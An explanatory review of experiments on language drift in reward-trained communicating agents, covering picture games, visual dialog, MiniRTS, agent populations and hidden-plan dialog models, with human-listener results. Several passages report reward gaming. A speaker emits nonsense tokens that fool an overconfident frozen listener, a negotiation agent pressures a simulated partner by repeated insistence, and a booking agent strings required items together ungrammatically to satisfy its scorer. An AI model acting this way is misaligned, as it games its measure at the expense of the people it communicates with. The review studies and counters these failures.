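Asking a listener to pick something out using a message tests the message more directly than asking a rater to judge it, because a wrong pick reveals a failure even when the message reads well. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested messages this way, giving each speaker's messages to the agent it had trained with, to an agent it had never interacted with, and to people.

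### One game with three listeners

The speaker and the listener see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a picture, and both score 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes with about six human-written captions each. The captions often mention two characters called Mike and Jenny.

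Lazaridou and colleagues first checked that English was good enough for the game. On difficult pairs, in which the two pictures are similar, human listeners chose correctly 81% of the time when they received a random human caption of the target. Listeners reached 97% when a human speaker saw both pictures and chose the most useful caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but it seems clear that a true caption can fail to identify the target.

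Each trained speaker was then tested with three kinds of listener. The joint listener had learned alongside the speaker, so the two could adapt to each other. The fixed listener had learned from human captions that shared few words with the captions of the other picture, and it did not change afterwards. The human listeners gave 400 answers for each speaker. The researchers mixed messages from several speakers in each session so that people could not get used to one speaker's habits.

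The speakers differed in how they combined English with reward. One started with no language and invented a protocol from 100 symbols. Another only imitated human captions and ignored the other picture. Reward fine-tuning then trained this captioning speaker on the game with REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty of weight 0.1. Multi-task training taught a speaker captioning and the game at the same time. The rerankers, explained below, kept the captioning model frozen. The table gives the share of correct choices on the difficult pairs.

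| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioning only (greedy) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Multi-task, captioning weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reranking, product of experts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
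| Reranking, noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

People could only guess at the symbols used by the speaker that did best with its partner. Among the speakers that knew English, reward fine-tuning lowered people's success the most. Their success rate was 0.78 with the speaker that had never played the game and 0.62 with the fine-tuned one, although fine-tuning raised success with the partner from 0.77 to 0.82.

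The KL penalty raised human success to 0.69, recovering less than half of the loss. It improved the grammar much more. A language model without access to the pictures assigned the unpenalized messages an average log-probability of −442, compared with −11.75 with the penalty and −8.63 for plain captioning. For one picture, the unpenalized speaker wrote "it is camping" and then kept repeating "camping". The penalized speaker wrote that Mike was sitting on the tent, which is good English but wrong. The penalty also lowered success with the partner to 0.79, removing most of the gain.

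The experiment may understate the benefits of fine-tuning, because the captioning model took only one picture as input and so the fine-tuned speaker did not receive the picture it was supposed to rule out. This may explain why fine-tuning helped so little with the speaker's partner, but it does not explain why performance with people fell, since the plain captioning speaker had the same limitation.

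### Choosing among finished sentences

Reranking separates the writing of a message from the decision to send it:

1. A captioning model learns from human captions, and the researchers then freeze it.
2. For each target, the frozen model proposes 20 sentences.
3. A second network scores the sentences, taking both pictures into account.
4. The speaker sends a sentence chosen by these scores, and the reward adjusts only the scoring network.

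This protects grammar because training on reward does not change the captioning model, which writes the sentences. Reward can only change which of the 20 sentences the speaker picks, whereas in a speaker trained word by word it can also change the sentences themselves.

The noisy-channel version scores a sentence s by

P(target | s, both pictures) × P(s | target picture)

The first factor is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading s, and reward trains this estimate. The second is the probability that the frozen captioning model gives to the sentence. Suppose, in an invented case, that Mike wears a hat in both pictures but stands next to a tent only in the target. With three candidates, the scores might be:

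| Candidate | Chance that the listener picks the target | Captioning probability | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike is wearing a hat | 0.50 | 0.60 | 44% |
| Mike is next to the tent | 0.95 | 0.38 | 53% |
| The tent is in Mike | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3% |

The useful sentence becomes more likely than the most typical one, while the odd sentence stays rare even though this listener responds to it. The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty with a weight of 1, where the reward is the logarithm of the first factor.

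With human listeners, the noisy-channel speaker scored 0.86, significantly higher than plain captioning at 0.78. This was close to the 0.87 scored by a simple rule that picks the human caption sharing the fewest words with the other picture's captions. Some of the noisy-channel speaker's advantage comes from seeing both pictures, which the fine-tuned speakers could not do, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of frozen weights.

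The other version, called a product of experts, learns directly which sentences to favour for a given pair of pictures, without estimating the listener's choice. In the variant with the highest human score, it ignores the captioning probabilities. It scored 0.92 with its partner and 0.81 with people. It also sometimes changed the meaning of a word, as in "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" apparently meant the ground. Freezing the captioning model therefore protects grammar better than meaning, because the model makes some mistakes and reward can teach the speaker to select them.

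Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to fail with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose sentences depend only loosely on the situation. If one in ten of the model's sentences is useful, a set of 20 contains at least one useful sentence 88% of the time. If one in a hundred is useful, the chance falls to 18%. Training the reranker cannot help when the set contains no useful sentence.

### True captions with a private meaning

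Wrong words and broken grammar can lower human listeners' scores even without pragmatic drift. To isolate this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioning model's proposals with captions that people had written for the target picture. The product-of-experts speaker could only choose among these captions, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers then used reward to train larger and larger parts of the two agents, including the networks that encode pictures.

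| Parts that learned from the game | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Choice of caption, speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of caption, both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At first, people understood the speaker better than its own partner did. As more parts learned, the partner's success rose and people's success fell, although the supply of captions stayed the same.

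In one test pair, Mike wore a hat in both pictures and the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". A person has to guess which picture this means, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat or a darker image, but did not determine what it was. A convention about brightness would fit the results, because the gap appeared when the image networks could change, and Bouchacourt and Baroni had already found agents that relied on image patterns with no English name.

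If people always choose correctly when a caption fits only the target and guess when it fits both pictures, a success rate of 0.92 suggests that about 16% of the captions were ambiguous, and a rate of 0.88 suggests about 24%.

There is strong evidence that the agents' understanding moved away from people's, but weaker evidence that people ended up worse off. The partner's gain of 8 points over about 1,000 pairs is far too large to be due to chance. If each human figure here is also based on 400 independent answers, a difference of 4 points would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The test also covers only one game and one type of speaker, so it shows that pragmatic drift can occur without the other kinds but provides little evidence of how often it does.

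### Training against a fixed listener

If co-adaptation causes the private meanings, freezing the listener should prevent them. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers using rewards from the fixed listener.

| Speaker | People, after training with the joint listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
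| Multi-task, captioning weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy channel | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With a fixed listener, people understood the fine-tuned speaker and the product of experts better, but their understanding of the noisy-channel speaker hardly changed, and they understood the multi-task speaker slightly less well. The paper's summary that a fixed listener helps the weaker speakers is therefore only partly right.

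The last column also shows that a fixed listener can be a good stand-in for people until a speaker optimizes against it. When the multi-task speaker and the product of experts had trained with a joint listener, the fixed listener matched human success to two decimal places. After they had trained against the fixed listener itself, it overestimated human success by 12 and 7 points, respectively.

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, produced an extreme case. A speaker had to tell a frozen listener, trained on captions such as "blue circle", which of three pictures of coloured shapes to pick. The speaker started with no English and learned only from the listener's choices. With a vocabulary of the 15 words used in the captions, it succeeded 80% of the time with new listeners. With the 51,000 word pieces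 of GPT-2, it succeeded 94% of the time on new games with its training listener, but 36% with other listeners trained on the same kind of captions, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the word pieces it sent came from the captions.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the listener's overconfidence. Co-adaptation was not the cause, because the listener could not adapt. It had never learned what most of the word pieces meant but still responded to them with near certainty, and the speaker learned to produce nonsense that triggered the right response. To fix this, they rewarded the speaker by the average response of up to 30 separately trained listeners. These responded similarly to real captions but differently to nonsense, so nonsense received less reward. With 30 listeners, the speaker did about as well with new listeners as with familiar ones, and the share of caption words rose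 to 48%. No people took part, so it is unknown whether they would have understood the rest.

A frozen listener with a broad knowledge of English can make messages clearer to people. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, started with a captioning model that had learned from Conceptual Captions, a set of web pictures with the text that websites attach to them. They trained it by REINFORCE to help CLIP, a frozen network that had learned from 400 million pictures with text, find the target among 100 pictures. BLEU against the human captions fell from 7.3 to 3.9, which would normally count as drift. People then tried to find the target among ten similar pictures:

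| Captions | Correct choices by people |
|---|---|
| Captioning model before reward training | 36.2% |
| Human captions from the web | 42.8% |
| Captioning model after reward training | 47.6% |

The web captions were often poor descriptions. One read "digital art selected for the #". The original model reproduced it word for word, while the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of the trained model were mostly colours. Dessì and colleagues' training had moved the model away from its reference text towards plainer English, which lowered its BLEU score. The comparison does not show that the model describes pictures better than people can, because people had written the captions to accompany web pages.

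### Conversations about a hidden picture

All of these games stop after one message. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained two agents to talk about a picture for ten rounds. A-BOT sees the picture. Q-BOT sees only a one-sentence caption and asks questions. After each answer, Q-BOT predicts the list of numbers that an image network computes for the hidden picture, and both agents receive the reward

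distance before the round − distance after the round

where the distance is between the prediction and the true numbers. If it goes from 10 to 7 and then to 8, the rewards are 3 and −1. Added up over the conversation, they equal the total improvement, so the agents gain nothing by making a bad guess and then correcting it.

Both agents first learned from human dialogues about 68,000 pictures. Das and colleagues then introduced reward gradually, so that one bad question or answer would not disrupt the conversation. At first, the agents imitated people for nine rounds of each dialogue and learned from reward only in the tenth. With each further pass through the data, they learned from reward in one more round.

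Reward training improved the agents' picture guessing and made A-BOT less evasive. After imitation alone, A-BOT often gave safe answers such as "I can't tell", which are common in human dialogues but do not help Q-BOT. To test whether people could follow the conversations, Das and colleagues had them read ten rounds and guess which of 16 pictures the agents were discussing. The correct picture's average rank in the readers' guesses was 3.70 after imitation and 2.73 after reward training. The researchers conclude that the agents "do not deviate off English". The test shows that reward training made the dialogues more informative to people, but people can extract information from faulty English too, and these readers never had to talk to an agent.

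In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) replaced Q-BOT with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and renamed A-BOT "ALICE". Each worker asked ALICE nine questions about a hidden picture, then clicked on pictures in a pool until they found the right one. The table gives the average position of the right picture, so lower is better.

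| Questioner | ALICE after imitation | ALICE after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Q-BOT after imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Q-BOT after reward training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The two versions of ALICE did not differ significantly when working with people (p = 0.44), who also rated them about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between AI agents does not seem to predict progress with people.

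The other rows of the table weaken this conclusion. Reward training of ALICE also made little difference when Q-BOT asked the questions. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the questioner, whom people had replaced in this experiment. Das and colleagues had noticed that the trained Q-BOT asks questions that A-BOT is good at answering, a skill a newcomer would not have. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that ALICE's language drifted. A better test would have people answer the trained Q-BOT's questions, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed for future work.

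### Recent tests with larger models

Few studies since 2024 have tested with people agents that were trained in simulated games. A related study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), reports a tension between a model's performance on grade-school math problems and how easily human judges can follow its solutions.

The closest recent counterpart to the picture games is in Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues' *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025). They wanted a speaker that shortens its descriptions as a conversation goes on, as people do when "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" becomes "the patio". Each game has four pictures and 20 turns, so the speaker describes each picture five times. The speaker is Gemma-3-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model that processes text and pictures.

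In training, the speaker generates four descriptions of the target, and a listener model guesses from each. Training then makes the shortest description that led to a correct guess more probable relative to every description that was longer or failed. The method has a KL term, with a coefficient chosen based on the listener's accuracy. Only the speaker learns during these games, so the two models cannot co-adapt through weight updates.

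People who then played with the trained speaker understood it better over time. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game, while listeners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition, listeners responded 52% faster. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A speaker rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7%. The invented codes that Chaabouni and colleagues studied were also long when the reward did not depend on length.

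Some of the shortened messages would count as structural drift if measured with a language model, because the speaker tended to drop function words such as articles and prepositions. The human listeners could follow these messages because they had seen the longer versions earlier in the same game. Lazaridou's agents, by contrast, formed conventions with their partners over thousands of training games that no human listener had seen. Vaduguru and colleagues tested only listeners who played from the start, so their results do not show whether a newcomer would understand the final messages.

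### What human tests catch and what they cost

Language-model scores and overlap with human captions do not detect pragmatic drift, and relying on them in the picture game would have meant choosing the wrong speaker. Plain captioning had a higher log-probability under the language model than noisy-channel reranking (−8.63 against −10.02), and the two shared the same proportion of three-word sequences with human captions, but people understood the reranked messages better. In multi-task training, a tenfold increase in the captioning weight improved the language-model score from −18.08 to −10.68 but did not help human listeners.

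Scores from human listeners need a baseline, because people also fail with messages that training hasn't distorted. On the difficult pairs, they failed with 19% of random human captions. Vague messages and private meanings lower the score in the same way, and Lazaridou and colleagues could tell them apart only because they also had the partner agent's score on the same messages.

Testing a finished speaker is fairly cheap. Vaduguru and colleagues paid $1.50 for a game of 20 guesses, plus 4 cents for each correct guess. Chattopadhyay and colleagues paid $5 for a session of ten games, plus bonuses of up to $3, so their 560 games cost between $280 and $448 in pay. The practical demands were heavier, because they had to build a system that connected workers to a live agent, and nearly a quarter of the workers who started a session did not finish it. Each worker could take part only once, because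 people learn to predict an agent's answers and would carry that knowledge into the next test.

Training with people would cost far more. Dessì and colleagues' model wrote about 5.6 million captions during reward training on the web pictures. Paying human listeners to make one guess per caption would cost about $420,000 for a single run at 7.5 cents a guess, the base rate in Vaduguru's games. Researchers therefore train against model listeners, and some now use them for testing as well. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as its listener after the model performed about as well as people in a pilot study.

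That agreement may not carry over to other games. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), human pairs identified the target 87.6% of the time, and model listeners did much worse than people when the descriptions were written by humans. But two model listeners did better than people with some descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage when 15 people and several models tried to pick out invented flags from GPT's descriptions. People did about as well as the average model, but a GPT listener beat them in all three conditions. The paper suggests that GPT may be better at the task in general, or better at decoding messages from a similar model. If the second explanation is right, a test that uses the same model as speaker and listener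 would overestimate how much people understand.

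## Experiments that vary tasks, partners and training schedules

Training with human listeners costs too much for most projects, so researchers have looked for other ways to keep agents from earning rewards by giving words private meanings. They have given agents more tasks or more partners and changed when the agents imitate people. One team kept the reward from changing the part of the network that produces the words.

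### A strategy game with three rule sets

In the two-message game of Jacob and colleagues, a listener can keep the English meanings of messages by serving two speakers with opposite tasks. They tested the same idea on neural networks in MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army of units such as archers, cavalry and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's base. The speaker picks an order such as "attack with dragon". The listener reads it and commands every unit, choosing from up to 10²⁴ combinations of commands in one turn.

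Both agents first learned from 5,392 games that people had played in the same two roles, which contained 76,045 orders with matching actions. The speaker could send only the 500 most common orders. The agents then trained with a policy gradient method and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. Their opponents were simple programs that each built one type of unit.

The rule sets differ in how effective each type of unit is against the others. Some speaker-listener pairs trained only on the original rules. In the multitask version, three speakers, one for each rule set, shared a single listener. Jacob and colleagues then tested each listener under the original rules, both with its own speaker and with a speaker trained only to imitate people. A listener that has learned to interpret orders differently from people should do worse with the second speaker.

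| Listener's training | Total games | Wins with its own speaker | Wins with the imitating speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | – | 30.3% |
| One rule set | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One rule set | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three rule sets | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three rule sets | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

With 15,000 games per rule set, the multitask listener did better with both speakers, by 10.8 and 12.3 points, but it had played three times as many games in total. When both listeners had played 45,000 games, the single-task listener won far more often with its own speaker. With the imitating speaker, the listeners differed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because each win rate comes from 2,000 games.

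The multitask listener dropped 15.8 points when it switched to the imitating speaker, while the single-task listener dropped 27.7. Part of each drop must come from the imitating speaker's weaker strategy, but both tests used the same speaker. With speakers trained under three further rule sets, the multitask listener also had a win rate 2 to 4 points higher for the same total number of games. This advantage may reflect broader fighting skill as well as better English, because the multitask listener had already practised under varied rules.

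The listeners depended on the orders they received. Under one of the additional rule sets, the multitask listener won 88.3% of games with a speaker trained for those rules and 33.2% with a speaker that gave random orders.

### When misunderstanding an order wins games

Jacob and colleagues also checked the meanings of orders directly, by recording which unit the listener built when ordered to build a named one. For each name, they calculated the probability that the listener built something else, then added up these probabilities, so a listener that always built the named unit would score 0. The total was 2.98 after training on one rule set and 1.98 after training on three. They do not give the total before reward training, so some of the mismatch may come from the human games.

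Jacob and colleagues suspect that "swordman" drifted more than most words because building the slightly stronger spearmen instead won games. The rules of the other two training games suggest why multitask training would work against this. A higher number means a more effective attack:

| Attack | Original rules | Second rule set | Third rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swordman against cavalry | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
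| Spearman against cavalry | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Swordman against dragons | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spearman against dragons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rules, building spearmen by mistake helps against cavalry. Under the second set, the same mistake leaves the player with units that cannot hurt dragons, and under the third it makes the army much weaker against cavalry. A shared listener that always built spearmen would therefore lose games for the other two speakers. Adding tasks keeps a word's meaning from drifting only if misreading the word hurts performance in some of them. Three rule sets that all favoured spearmen would have strengthened the drift.

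### Communities of dialogue agents

A private convention can also be a problem when an agent has several partners. If a speaker and one listener come to use "hat" for the book, the speaker fails with any listener that still understands "hat" in the ordinary way. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, using the hidden-picture conversations of Das and colleagues, in which a questioner and an answerer share a reward for the questioner's guess.

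Das and colleagues concluded that the agents in their earlier experiment did not deviate from English, but Agarwal and colleagues write that reward training had quickly led those agents away from natural language. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a single pair of agents with modified networks and the same gradual shift from imitation to reward, the pair became incoherent. In one exchange, the questioner asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replied "you couldn't be late teens, his".

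They compared this pair with two small communities, one with three answerers and one questioner, and the other with three questioners and one answerer. For each batch of pictures, the program picked one of the three at random to talk to the single agent. Afterwards, 61 people ranked the dialogues of four systems from 1 (best) to 4, for 102 pictures. In a separate test, each answerer ranked 100 possible answers to a question. The first column below shows the average of 1 divided by the position in that ranking of the answer a person had given, so a perfect score is 1.

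| Training | Score for the human answer | People's rank: relevance of questions | People's rank: relevance of answers | People's rank: grammar of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.610 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 0.459 | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 2.20 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

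The communities kept nearly all of the language quality that the pair lost, and Agarwal and colleagues report no loss in picture guessing.

All three reward-trained systems trained for equally long, so each member of a group of three had only about a third as many conversations as an agent in the pair and may have drifted less for that reason. The agent alone in its role had as many conversations as an agent in the pair, and its language also held up. For example, the single answerer's replies ranked 1.84 for relevance. But each of its partners had changed less, so slower learning may still explain part of the benefit.

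### How a whole population can drift

A small extension of the two-message game separates these effects. Let one speaker play with N listeners in turn. Each listener plays only one game in N and so learns at 1/N of the speed. If S is the speaker's probability of using English correctly and L is the listeners' average, the rates are

dS/dt = L − ½
dL/dt = (S − ½)/N

Solving these equations shows that English survives if (S − ½) + √N × (L − ½) starts above 0. With one listener, this reduces to the earlier condition that S + L > 1.

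| Starting values | One listener | Five listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker 0.3, listeners 0.6 | Meanings reverse | English survives |
| Speaker 0.7, listeners 0.4 | English survives | Meanings reverse |

In the first row, the five listeners change so slowly that the speaker adapts to them before they adapt to it, so they act partly like a frozen listener. One odd listener does little harm, since four listeners at 0.7 and one at 0.2 still average 0.6. In the second row, the listeners share a mistake and move a good speaker away from English. A population averages out its members' individual errors but can spread an error that most of them share. In the communities of Agarwal and colleagues, the three agents in a role all started as copies of one pretrained network, so they began with the same errors.

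Agents can also understand one another well without using English. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues added a third agent to a pair that had started without a language, the agents' codes became more alike but no closer to a human language. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, found a similar gap among agents that had learned some English. They trained populations of 50 agents, with different random starting weights, on either 1,000 or 10,000 human captions. They then trained one student to imitate each population. Both students did well with agents from their own population that they had not trained with, but the student from the 10,000-caption population did significantly better with human captions. A student's success with unfamiliar agents from its population is therefore weak evidence that people would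 understand the student.

### A population that keeps its past members

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that fixed populations fail because their members become too similar. The agents start with different random weights, but with enough training they all adapt to one another and settle on the same private conventions. Their remedy is to store past versions of the agents and keep training against them:

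1. A speaker and a listener learn from 5,000 human captions.
2. The program stores a copy of each. It keeps up to 200 speakers and 200 listeners, sampled evenly from the whole run.
3. A "meta-listener" trains with all the stored speakers, and a "meta-speaker" with all the stored listeners.
4. The newest ordinary speaker trains by reward with the meta-listener, and the newest ordinary listener with the meta-speaker. Both then imitate human captions again.
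5. The program stores the results and returns to step 3.

At the end, the two meta-agents train once more on the human captions and become the finished agents.

The meta-agents learn to adjust quickly to a partner. If Jₖ(θ) is the loss with stored partner k when the meta-agent has weights θ, training minimizes

Σ Jₖ(θ − a∇Jₖ(θ))

The expression in brackets gives the meta-agent's weights after one small training step, of size a, with that partner. The method therefore searches for weights that work well with any stored partner after a single step. The stored agents never change, so they cannot adapt to a new private convention, and the oldest are close to the pretrained English.

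Gupta and colleagues used two games, each with a vocabulary of 100 words. In one, the speaker described a photograph in English so that the listener could pick it out of ten. In the other, the speaker translated an English sentence into German, and the listener picked the original from 15 similar English sentences. The table gives the speaker's BLEU scores against human captions and translations.

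| Training | English captions | German translations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Alternating imitation and self-play | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with regular resets to pretrained agents | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The fixed population did slightly worse than the two methods that use a single pair, so having more partners did not help by itself. The two populations that kept bringing in different agents did best. Resetting some members to their pretrained weights gave most of the benefit without meta-learning, and Elastic Reset later applied a similar idea to single agents.

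Gupta and colleagues also ran the training five times and paired speakers with listeners from different runs. Agents from growing populations lost little accuracy with these unfamiliar partners, while agents from fixed populations did best with their own partners. This fits the explanation that fixed populations settle on private conventions, but the team does not show directly that members of a fixed population became more alike during training.

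With 45 students as partners, agents from the growing population also did better than agents from the other methods, as both speakers and listeners. Gupta and colleagues treat the remaining gap between these human-agent pairs and human pairs as a measure of pragmatic drift, but ordinary mistakes also widen that gap. For example, one of their speakers described a black bear on a road as a black dog, which would mislead any listener.

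The method still depends on human text. With 2,000 captions instead of 5,000, the pair of agents with the highest accuracy in the photograph game had learned no English, and its BLEU score was about 0.

### Imitation before, after or between rounds of self-play

When human examples are scarce, the timing of the agents' exposure to them matters. Researchers studying emergent communication often hoped to let agents invent a language first and connect it to English later. Lowe and colleagues compared that order with the reverse, and with schedules that alternate between training on human examples and training the agents together. They judged each schedule by how well the listener understood messages in the target language, so their results do not directly measure drift in what the speaker wrote.

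In their simpler game, an object has six properties with ten possible values each, and a message names the six values using a vocabulary of 60 words. An ideal learner could work out all 60 meanings from 14 well-chosen examples. The trained agents needed the fewest examples when they saw every example before self-play. Self-play helped only when the agents started with at least 17 examples.

An invented case shows why the order of self-play and learning from human examples matters. Suppose that in English A means blue, B means red and C means green, but self-play has settled on A for red, B for blue and C for green. A human example then teaches the agents that A means blue. Now both A and B mean blue, and no word means red. If the agents learn the human example first, self-play rewards them for using B and C for the other two colours, because the task requires a different word for each colour.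 Lowe and colleagues observed both outcomes in a version of their game with one property and ten words.

Self-play can assign the wrong meanings to words that the examples leave unexplained. If there are four such words, all 4! = 24 ways of assigning the remaining meanings to them fit the examples and solve the task, but only one matches English. If there is only one such word, it must take the one remaining meaning for the agents to solve the task.

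The team also tested the opposite order, with self-play first, and gave it an unrealistic advantage. In place of languages invented through self-play, they wrote 50 artificial ones with exactly the structure of the target language but with the words and their order shuffled. A student that learned from these languages before seeing human-style examples still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as a student whose population had seen the examples first.

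In the harder game, the listener had to use an English caption to pick one photograph out of ten. One round of imitation followed only by self-play did much worse than the alternating schedules. Understanding of English usually fell during each block of self-play, then rose above its previous level in the next block of imitation. The best approach was therefore to use all the human examples at the start and keep returning to them.

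The alternating schedules differed little. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to reduced drift but doubt that the ranking would hold for other tasks. Their results support the alternating updates used for the 2017 negotiation agents but do not identify a best ratio.

### Rewarding a plan instead of words

Alternating schedules repair the language after training on reward has damaged it. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) tried to prevent the damage by dividing the agent into two parts. The first reads the conversation and chooses a hidden plan of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values. The second turns the plan into a sentence. Both parts learn from human dialogues, without labels for what the symbols mean.

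Reward training then changes only the choice of plan. The part that writes sentences stays fixed, much like the frozen captioning model in reranking. The policy gradient also has to assign credit across far fewer choices, because the agent picks one plan per turn instead of a long series of words.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 2017 negotiation game, against a simulated partner that did not learn. The agent rewarded for individual words had one supervised update after every four reward updates, as in the 2017 work, while the agent with hidden plans had no supervised updates.

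| Agent | Perplexity on human text | Points | Different replies used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reward training | 5.23 | 3.75 | 109 |
| Plans, before reward training | 5.35 | 2.65 | 58 |
| Words, after reward training | 8.23 | 7.61 | 5 |
| Plans, after reward training | 6.14 | 7.27 | 202 |

The two agents earned nearly the same reward, but one used only five sentences. It had learned that the simulated partner would give in if the agent kept insisting on the hat and the ball. The agent with hidden plans used a range of tactics, such as asking what the partner wanted or proposing a different split.

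The second test used MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 human dialogues about tasks such as booking trains. The agent's replies replaced each of the system's turns in a recorded dialogue, and the agent received a reward if its replies contained everything the customer had asked for.

| Agent | Perplexity on human text | BLEU | Successful dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reward training | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
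| Plans, before reward training | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
| Words, after reward training | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Plans, after reward training | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

The word-level agent had learned to list train numbers, places and days with hardly any grammar, because the scoring program rewarded mentioning the right items regardless of the sentence around them. No second agent took part in this training, so co-adaptation cannot have caused the drift. One supervised update per hundred reward updates made the word-level agent more fluent but lowered its success.

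Hidden plans protected fluency well, although BLEU still fell by a third. Neither experiment tested whether they also protect meaning, because neither included a learning partner or a human listener. If both agents had been learning, the plan that produces "There are three balls in the pool" could have come to mean something else while the sentence stayed fluent.

The form of the plan also matters. When Zhao and colleagues used continuous numbers instead of symbols, reward training was unstable and often broke the model. They suspect that reward training produced plans unlike any that the sentence-writing part was trained on, so that part could not express them sensibly.

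### Learning descriptions alongside the task

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) taught agents a simple language while they learned the task. In one task, four agents on an 18-by-18 grid try to catch two prey, and each agent sees only the five-by-five area around it. A program with hand-written rules describes each agent's view by naming the direction of any visible prey, such as "North" or "South East". The agents learn to produce these descriptions, to match descriptions with observations, and to earn reward by catching prey. The program can describe any observation, so the agents never run out of correct examples.

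Across five tasks, agents that learned to describe the scene in a simple language ended with better results than three types of agents that invented their own codes. The descriptive messages averaged 1.19 words. Two further comparisons suggest that the language helped with more than sharing information. Agents that learned the descriptions but could not send messages did better than silent agents that had not learned them. Agents that sent everything they saw as raw data did worse than those using the simple language, even though raw data contains more information. Toquebiau and colleagues conclude that learning to describe the scene helps agents form more useful internal representations of it.

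The shared language also made it easier for agents to work with new partners. The researchers formed groups of four from agents that had trained in up to four separate runs. Agents that used the taught language had the highest success rate in every mixture, and their success fell only moderately as the groups became more mixed. Some of that fall may be unrelated to language, since silent agents also did slightly worse in mixed groups.

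In a final test, the experimenters inserted messages by hand, and the agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named. The effect was less clear for "West" because these agents already tended to go left. The test had no human participants, but it shows that the words still influenced the agents' actions in roughly their intended sense.

The set-up avoids most of the difficulties of preventing drift. The language has a handful of words for things a program can check, and the correct descriptions remain available throughout training. A negotiator would need a program that can determine the right thing to say next, and no such program exists. The agents also started without a language, so the experiment does not test whether agents would retain a pretrained language.

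### What each method needs

The methods draw on different resources. The table lists what each experiment used, which is not necessarily the minimum.

| Method | Source of language | Partners and tasks | Additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks, Jacob and colleagues | 76,045 human orders with actions | Three rule sets, with a speaker for each | Three times as many games in total |
| Community, Agarwal and colleagues | Human dialogues about 82,000 pictures | Three agents in one of the roles | None |
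| Growing population, Gupta and colleagues | 5,000 captions | Up to 400 stored agents | Repeated training with stored agents |
| Alternating schedule, Lowe and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 captions | One pair, or 50 for the population version | Imitation between rounds of self-play |
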